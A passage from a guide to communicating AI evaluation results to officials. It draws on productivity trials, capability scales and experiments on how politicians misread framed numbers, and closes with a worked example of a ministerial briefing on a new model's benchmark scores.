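In a 2025 METR trial, Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range ran from 38% less to 9% more. By then, some programmers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the real saving was probably larger.

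All these trials used models much weaker than today's, so the effect sizes they measured are out of date, but two lessons should last longer. People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so a briefing should not present a staff survey as a measured saving. The effect on work also depends on the worker and the task as well as the model, so a new model's test scores can't replace a trial. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI companies, where it is unclear how directly better benchmark scores lead to higher productivity, and proposes tracking how researchers spend their time.

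A 40% cut in the time a task takes means that someone can do 67% more of those tasks per hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.67. But if they spend a quarter of a 40-hour week on that task, the cut saves them only four hours, or 10% of the week. A minister can see both effects from a sentence such as "Staff finished these reports in 40% less time, and reports take up a quarter of their week."

### Scales of levels

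The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators for governments in June 2025. They rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each ability has five levels. The lowest covers things computers have long been able to do, and the highest means AI matches all aspects of the human ability.

More than 50 experts, including psychologists and computer scientists, worked on the scales for about five years. They described in words what a system at each level can do, then placed current AI on the scales using suitable benchmarks where they existed and expert judgement elsewhere. In the 2025 edition, AI was at level 3 for language, creativity, vision and knowledge, and at level 2 for everything else.

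The scales cover abilities that software companies rarely advertise, such as handling objects, and an education ministry can compare them with the abilities a job needs. Each level also comes with a description, unlike an index score of 150 points.

The OECD's ratings describe AI as it stood around the end of 2024, which is already old for this field. Whole levels are too coarse to show a year's progress, and the steps between them may not be equal, so an average of the nine ratings would be meaningless. The biggest problem is that one level can't describe an uneven ability. The OECD rated problem solving at level 2 in 2025, yet models now solve research-level mathematics while still making mistakes on questions that most people find easy. A higher level would overstate what they do reliably, but level 2 doesn't reflect their ability in mathematics. The OECD called the first version a beta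 and acknowledged gaps in the available tests. A briefing that uses a level should therefore include its description and the date of the rating.

### What education research found about translated numbers

Nobody seems to have tested these translations against each other for AI, but education researchers have faced a very similar problem. Trials of teaching programmes report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. Few teachers can interpret gains in this form, so researchers translate them, often into "years of learning" or "months of progress".

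*Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (Baird and Pane, 2019) compared four ways to translate standardized effects and concluded that years of learning was the worst. One reason is that pupils don't learn at a constant rate. American pupils' reading scores rise by about 1.5 standard deviations between kindergarten and the end of first grade, but by only about 0.06 in the last year of high school (Hill and colleagues, 2008). A gain of 0.2 standard deviations therefore equals about seven weeks of learning for the youngest pupils and more than three years for the oldest.

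Baird and Pane recommended percentiles instead. At any age, a gain of 0.2 moves a pupil in the middle of the class from ahead of 50 pupils in 100 to ahead of 58.

Their other two options were the share of pupils who pass a threshold and a comparison with the effects of other programmes. The threshold version has the same fault as an AI milestone, because the result depends on where somebody set the threshold. A gain of 0.2 lifts the pass rate by 8 points if half the pupils would pass anyway, but by only about 2 points if 5% would.

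The choice of unit also affects how effective a programme seems. *How Should Educational Effects Be Communicated to Teachers?* (Hugues Lortie-Forgues, Ut Na Sio and Matthew Inglis, 2021) found that teachers judged the same effects differently when they were reported in different units. England's Education Endowment Foundation would convert a gain of 0.2 into about three months of extra progress, which might impress a head teacher more than "8 places in 100".

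#### "Human hours"

Hours of human work have a firmer basis than years of learning in one respect, because METR timed people on many of its tasks, while years of learning come from dividing a gain by an average rate. But an extra hour doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, because each doubling of the horizon takes roughly the same gain in test score. Going from one hour to two therefore takes a much larger gain than going from 26 hours to 27.

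The hours a task takes may not always indicate how hard it is for a model. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with the models' success. He also warns that the unit becomes vague for very long tasks. People do most projects that last several months in teams, while METR's tasks are for one person working alone. If a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace someone who reports to a manager every week or only someone working in isolation.

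#### "PhD level"

The phrase "PhD-level" is usually based on a test such as GPQA, where a high score shows that a model beats the average PhD holder at multiple-choice questions. But universities award PhDs for original research, and the phrase also leads readers to assume that the model can do everything that all PhD holders can do. Bengio and colleagues describe models that answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

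A percentile would be a better translation, as it was for pupils. Saying that a model "scored higher than 80 of the 100 scientists who took the test" doesn't imply that it is equivalent to someone with a degree. Calculating a percentile requires individual scientists' scores, which testers don't always publish.

This evidence shows that a translation that feels natural can be the least accurate one, so writers shouldn't choose it because it comes to mind easily. It doesn't prove that ministers would react to "PhD level" as teachers react to units of progress.

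### Choose the translation by the decision

The writer should start from the decision the reader has to make and look for measurements that bear directly on it. Converting a test score afterwards is a poor substitute. For example, multiplying a high coding score by a programmer's salary doesn't measure how much money was saved.

| Decision | Translation | What must go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a danger | Milestone | Who tested it, the defences, the help the model had and the typical cost |
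| Hand a task to AI | Comparison with professionals on that task | Wins, ties and losses, and the share of work usable without correction |
| Set staffing or budgets | Trial of staff with and without AI | The share of the week the task takes up, and the date of the model |
| Plan schooling or training over many years | Scale of levels | The description of the level and the date of the rating |
| Follow the pace of progress | Time horizon | The success rate and the field |

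Often nobody has measured what the reader needs to know, but a department can measure it cheaply. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes picking tasks that people do regularly, trying AI on them, and repeating this later to see how much the AI has improved. An office could take 50 pieces of its own past work, have a model redo them, and ask experienced staff to compare the two versions without knowing which is which. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, which is enough to tell a model that nearly always loses from one that usually wins. The staff should also record how many of the model's 50 pieces they would have sent out unchanged.

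## Test the summary on the officials who will read it

Most of the experiments behind the advice on wording used patients, students, shoppers or members of the public. Researchers have also tested several groups of people in office, who seem to make much the same mistakes, even though ministers and senior officials regularly work with numbers and have staff to check them.

### Politicians and the wording of a choice

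*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 experiment in which 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel answered a classic question. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the government can choose between two responses. Each MP read one of two equivalent descriptions of this choice. Some read that the first response would certainly save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone. The rest read that 400 people would certainly die under the first response, while the second carried a two-thirds chance that everyone would die.

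According to the study's supporting materials, 41% of the MPs who read about lives saved took the gamble, compared with 80% of those who read about deaths. Among 1,557 citizens of the same countries, the figures were 36% and 71%, so the wording affected politicians about as much as citizens. The effect was not statistically clear among the Israeli MPs, but there were only 29 of them.

In a later round, 382 MPs decided whether to put another $100 million into a disappointing loan scheme that had already cost $500 million. Of the MPs, 84% voted for the money, compared with 71% of citizens. The MPs voted much the same way whether the scheme was $50 million or $200 million short (86% and 81% in favor).

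*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) found that describing outcomes as gains or losses also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found the same effect among staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry. These staff also tended to interpret evidence in line with their ideology, though discussing it with colleagues may have reduced some of the bias.

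*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) is the closest match to an AI summary, closer than a question about a disease that threatens 600 people. It surveyed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties in November 2025. Each participant saw pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice or staff wellbeing, with 15 facts about each, and chose which to recommend. The researchers varied the facts at random, including how they stated the programme's effect.

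The participants, who work in government, were more than 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if they read the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. Medical researchers found the same preference for ratios in patients and doctors. Participants also rated a study as more rigorous when its effect was large, although its methods were the same. Real signs of rigour made much less difference. Raising the number of people in the evaluation from 20 to 5,000 made a recommendation only about 3 percentage points more likely.

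An official who hears that a model "more than doubled" its score may therefore overestimate the improvement and put too much trust in the test. The sample is limited, since only 0.7% of the people invited took part and 2.5% of participants held elected office.

### Numbers that clash with a reader's views

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave Danish councillors a table of parents' opinions about two schools.

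| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 |
| School B | 47 | 9 |

School B did better, with 84% of its parents satisfied compared with 77% of school A's. About three quarters of the councillors who saw the schools labelled A and B gave the right answer. Others saw the same figures labelled "public school" and "private school", which mattered because Danish politicians disagree about how far private providers should deliver public services. A second version was about road maintenance. Between 84% and 98% of councillors read the figures correctly when the figures suited their existing view, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures clashed most strongly with it.

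More evidence didn't close the gap between councillors whose views it supported and those whose views it contradicted. In a third experiment, on rehabilitation centres, councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures that all pointed the same way. The first group answered correctly more often with more rows (92% with five, up from 77% with one), while the second group hardly improved. The gap widened clearly in only one of the experiment's two versions, so it is less safe to conclude that extra figures widen it.

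Baekgaard and colleagues surveyed 954 of Denmark's 2,445 councillors, one of the best samples of politicians in any study of this kind. The data were fictitious, which may have encouraged people to answer by instinct. Some councillors may also have drawn on what they knew about real schools, although they were asked to use only the table. In a matching survey, 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar bias.

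About a quarter of the councillors got a simple comparison wrong even when they had no reason to prefer either school. Most of them had probably compared 107 with 47. So a writer of an AI summary who has counts from tests of different sizes should convert them to rates out of 100 before showing them to anyone. Names can also matter as much as numbers. Officials may have strong views about a particular AI company, China or AI in general, and adding a third benchmark is unlikely to change how they read the first two.

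### How officials update, and what helps them

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) measured how far people change their minds when they see new results. The study tested 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw the results of two studies, and estimated again.

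Suppose an official expects a rise of 3 points, sees studies that average 5, and changes her estimate to 4. She has moved halfway towards the evidence. Participants moved further when the studies' results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. On one measure, the difference was about 17% of the distance. When the researchers left out people whose estimates had moved away from the evidence or past it, the difference shrank to between 5% and 8%, which could be due to chance.

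Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, though that finding is noisier. They still gave precision some weight when they had to divide real money between programmes, as people who saw wide confidence intervals for a programme gave it 8 percentage points less.

The three professions had similar biases but different initial expectations. Policymakers expected the largest effects and were surer of them than researchers were, even though they knew the research less well. It is hard to tell which way a similar bias would push readers of AI news, because a technology minister would welcome a big rise in a hacking score that would worry a security minister.

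In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers how much they would pay for study results of varying precision. People would pay more for a result shown with a 99% confidence interval than for the same result shown with a 95% interval, probably because they took "99%" to mean better evidence. They judged precision somewhat better when they saw the number of people in the study, though still not well. Printing the number of tasks next to the range may therefore help, as in "73 in 100, give or take 14, on 43 problems".

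In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested two ways of presenting evidence to 191 officials from 22 US federal agencies. The officials read about invented programmes and gave the highest price at which each would be worth funding. Some programmes had 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much impact as others, because they reached more people, lasted longer or changed something more important.

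The officials' valuations rose far more slowly than a programme's impact. Toma and Bell report an elasticity of 0.33, so valuations grew roughly as the cube root of impact. The officials valued a programme with ten times the impact about twice as much, and one with 1,000 times the impact about ten times as much.

| Presentation | Elasticity | How much more officials would pay for ten times the impact |
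|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| With the yearly cost per person helped already worked out | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Two versions of a programme side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

Both aids helped without adding any new facts about a programme. The officials could have worked out the cost per person themselves, but evidently most didn't. The side-by-side version made the difference between the two programmes hard to miss, because they differed in only one respect. Officials may have good reasons not to pay ten times as much, such as a fixed budget, but these can't explain why the presentation changed their answers.

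An AI report can match the side-by-side version by printing old and new results next to each other in the same format, as the earlier steps also recommend, and the cost calculation by giving a figure such as $168 for each time GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated network. Officials do want evidence. According to a research brief from Columbia Business School, 900 Brazilian municipal officials were willing to pay about $36 on average to learn the results of an evaluation, and they tended to change their beliefs afterwards.

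### Has anyone tested AI figures?

A short search found no experiment that showed officials or the public the same AI result in different forms, such as a benchmark score, an Elo lead or a time horizon, and then checked what they understood. There may be one that the search missed.

The closest study is *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), which told tax firms how much of the work in certain occupations AI could automate and compared their beliefs before and after. Firms also revised their estimates for occupations they had been told nothing about. For example, those that read about tax advisers and auditors raised their estimates for tax clerks. This may be sensible, since the jobs are related, but it suggests that readers apply an AI figure to more than it covers, much as the trade press turned the figure for hacking tasks into a claim about "AI capability".

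*Beliefs about Bots* tested whether information changes beliefs but didn't compare wordings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, which show that officials will answer questions about AI, but the surveys asked for their opinions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) presents its results at three levels of detail, starting with a plain-language "AI Nutrition Label" for each model. A label like this would be good to test.

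### A test that a small team can run

A team of two or three people can test a summary in about a week.

1. Write down the right answers first. Agree what the testers measured, the old and new results, a defensible range for the next result, and what the evidence would justify doing.
2. Write two or three versions. If one is the press release's wording and another adds the starting score, a difference in the answers must come from the starting score. If the versions differ in five ways, nobody will know which one mattered.
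3. Give each reader one version at random. Shuffling printed copies works, and so does a spreadsheet's random numbers. Letting one office have version A and another version B does not, because the offices may differ.
4. Take the summary away after a minute or two, as a busy day would.
5. Ask the questions below and let people answer in their own words.
6. Have someone who can't see which version each reader had mark the answers.

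| Question | How to mark it |
|---|---|
| What did the testers measure? | Right if the answer names the kind of task. Wrong if it names something broader, such as "intelligence" |
| How large was the change? | Ask for the old and new figures. Right if both are within 5 points |
| What will the next result be? Give a lowest and highest value. | Right if the range is possible and overlaps the one agreed in advance |
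| What would you do with this information? | Compare the versions. If they rest on the same evidence, readers should choose much the same action |

The marker can check the third answer again when the next result comes out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a model for this, as it gives the score at the time of each forecast, the median forecast and the eventual result. The median forecast was mostly close to the result on five benchmarks of AI research skills, but the forecasters followed AI closely, so officials would probably do worse. Checking whether readers' ranges are too narrow takes a dozen or so results, because for any one result all the readers are guessing the same number and may be wrong for the same reason.

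The misreadings of time horizons that Thomas Kwa of METR lists are a good starting point for a marking sheet. They help the marker identify the mistake when someone answers that the model "can work alone for 27 hours".

Officials may feel that they are being tested. Vivalt and Coville chose not to pay for correct answers because they thought policymakers would worry about giving a wrong one. They offered chocolate or coffee instead and said they only wanted to know what people thought. It also helps to tell officials that the team will rewrite the summary if readers misunderstand it.

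#### How many readers

The first five readers are worth more than any others. If a sentence misleads one reader in three, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five will misread it, because 1 − (2/3)⁵ is 0.87. A team can find its worst sentences this way without any statistics. Comparing two versions takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of readers needed for each version is:

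n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of readers who would answer correctly with each version. For the MPs' 41% and 80%, n is 21. The table gives the smallest difference that a test of each size would usually detect if the two shares lie on either side of 50%.

| Readers per version | Smallest difference it would usually find | Invitations needed for two versions, if 13% take part |
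|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points (30% against 70%) | About 310 |
| 50 | 27 points | About 770 |
| 100 | 19 points | About 1,540 |
| 400 | 10 points | About 6,150 |

Of the officials Toma and Bell invited, 13% completed their survey. Baekgaard and colleagues got responses from 39% by emailing every councillor in the country a personal link and two reminders. Vivalt and Coville got responses from 31% of the people at their workshops by surveying them during breaks, but from only 10% of past participants by email. Spohn and colleagues got 0.7% by emailing strangers. The best approach for a small team is therefore to survey people at an event they are already attending, and 40 to 100 officials is a realistic total.

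A test of that size will find large misunderstandings, such as reading a 60-point Elo lead as a landslide. It will miss effects as small as the 10 points that Spohn and colleagues found, and it can't show that two versions are equally good. Testing three versions leaves fewer readers for each. The team should also choose one main question beforehand, because comparing three versions with each other on four questions makes 12 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

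Toma and Bell got more data from a small sample by showing each official six programmes. A team could similarly give each reader summaries of four different AI results, choosing the version of each summary at random. Twenty readers would then give 80 answers, although these would provide less information than answers from 80 separate people.

Members of the public are easier to find than officials. Sheffer, Baekgaard and their colleagues all found similar patterns in politicians and citizens, so it is reasonable to use the public to narrow down the wording. But Toma and Bell's public sample was less sensitive to impact than the officials, with an elasticity of 0.21, though both aids helped there too. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* gives the gains as 0.25 for the side-by-side version and 0.17 for the cost calculation. Online answers also vary in quality, and 90%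 of the online workers Vivalt and Coville recruited in late 2022 failed the screening questions. A sensible plan is to compare versions on 200 to 400 screened members of the public and then try the best one on 20 officials.

### One briefing from start to finish

Suppose a science minister wants to know whether her officials should use Claude Fable 5.2 to help answer technical questions. The writer starts with two results. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of the model reports 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, the games whose rules players have to discover.

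*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the exam, with models answering without tools. The exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The starting point for ARC-AGI-3 is the score of under 1% from March 2026.

#### A draft that inflates

> AI is now nine times better at expert-level questions than in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 79% on a reasoning test that every AI failed in March. At this pace, it will outperform human experts in every field by next summer.

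The scores are right, and 74.2 ÷ 8 rounds to 9.3. The date comes from extending the trend in a straight line. The best score rose by about 3 points a month over 22 months, and at that pace it would reach 100% in August 2027.

#### A draft that plays down

> Claude Fable 5.2 still gets more than a quarter of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong, even with tools. It also scores 21 points below full marks on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve. Results like these may not reflect performance on real work.

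Every statement in this draft is also true, but someone who read only this draft would probably conclude that little had changed since 2025 and that the model is worse than an ordinary person at the games.

#### What to change

| Wording in the drafts | Why it misleads | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "nine times better" | The multiple mostly reflects a tiny starting score on questions chosen because AI failed them | Give both scores out of 100 and explain the 8 |
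| "scored 74.2%" | It leaves out the tools, which the 2025 models didn't have, so the rise isn't all due to better models | Name the setup for both scores |
| "a reasoning test that defeated every AI" | "Reasoning" is much broader than playing unfamiliar games | Describe the games |
| "by next summer" | A perfect exam score wouldn't mean outperforming experts at their jobs | Say what a score near the maximum would mean |
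| "still gets more than a quarter … wrong" | Without the earlier score, "still" suggests that nothing has improved | Give right and wrong answers, with the earlier result |
| "21 points short of full marks" | The average person would probably fall further short | Add a human score |
| "may not reflect real work" | This is true of every test, so it doesn't help the minister decide | Name the missing measurement and say how to get it |

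The final version uses OpenAI's estimate of 48 as the human score because it is the only one available, and it names OpenAI as the source. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it has little reason to make Anthropic's model look good.

#### The final version

> Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions with definite answers. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, got 74 of every 100 right and 26 wrong. In early 2025, the best model, without tools, got 8 right, partly because the exam's makers had thrown out questions that AI could already answer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games with unexplained rules, Claude scored 79 out of 100 on the standard setup. Leading models scored under 1 in March 2026. Players score higher by using fewer moves, and OpenAI estimates that the average person who tried the games would score 48. Neither score can rise much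 further, so small gains next year would not mean that progress had stopped. Trying Claude on 50 of our own technical questions would show how often it is right about them, which these tests do not measure.

The final version has no projected score. The two exam results come from different setups, so a line through them has no clear meaning, and errors in the answer key make the highest achievable score uncertain. The exam's makers have since published a refined set of 1,000 questions. Readers can still give a sensible range for the next record score, because it must fall between 74 and 100.

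The text is about 150 words long, which is probably near the limit for a minister's box. If only one sentence fits, it should keep both scores and both setups:

> With tools, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers 74 of every 100 questions on a very hard academic exam. In early 2025, the best AI model correctly answered 8 without tools.

The same marking sheet works for all three versions.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer to look for |
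|---|---|---|
| What did the testers measure? | Answers to hard academic questions, and skill at unfamiliar games | "How clever it is", or "how often it is right" |
| How large was the change? | From about 8 to about 74 in 100 on the exam | "Nine times", with no scores, or "not much" |
| What will the next best exam score be? | A range between 74 and 100 | Exactly 100, or a number below 74 |
| What would you do? | Try the model on the department's own questions and check its answers | Let it answer unchecked, or rule it out |

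The draft that exaggerates progress will probably do worst on the first and last questions, and the draft that plays it down will probably do worst on the second. The final version may fail in ways its writer can't foresee. For example, readers might expect 26 wrong answers in 100 on ordinary questions, which are much easier than the exam's. If two of the first five readers make this mistake, the writer should add "on questions much harder than most of ours" before showing the summary to anyone else.
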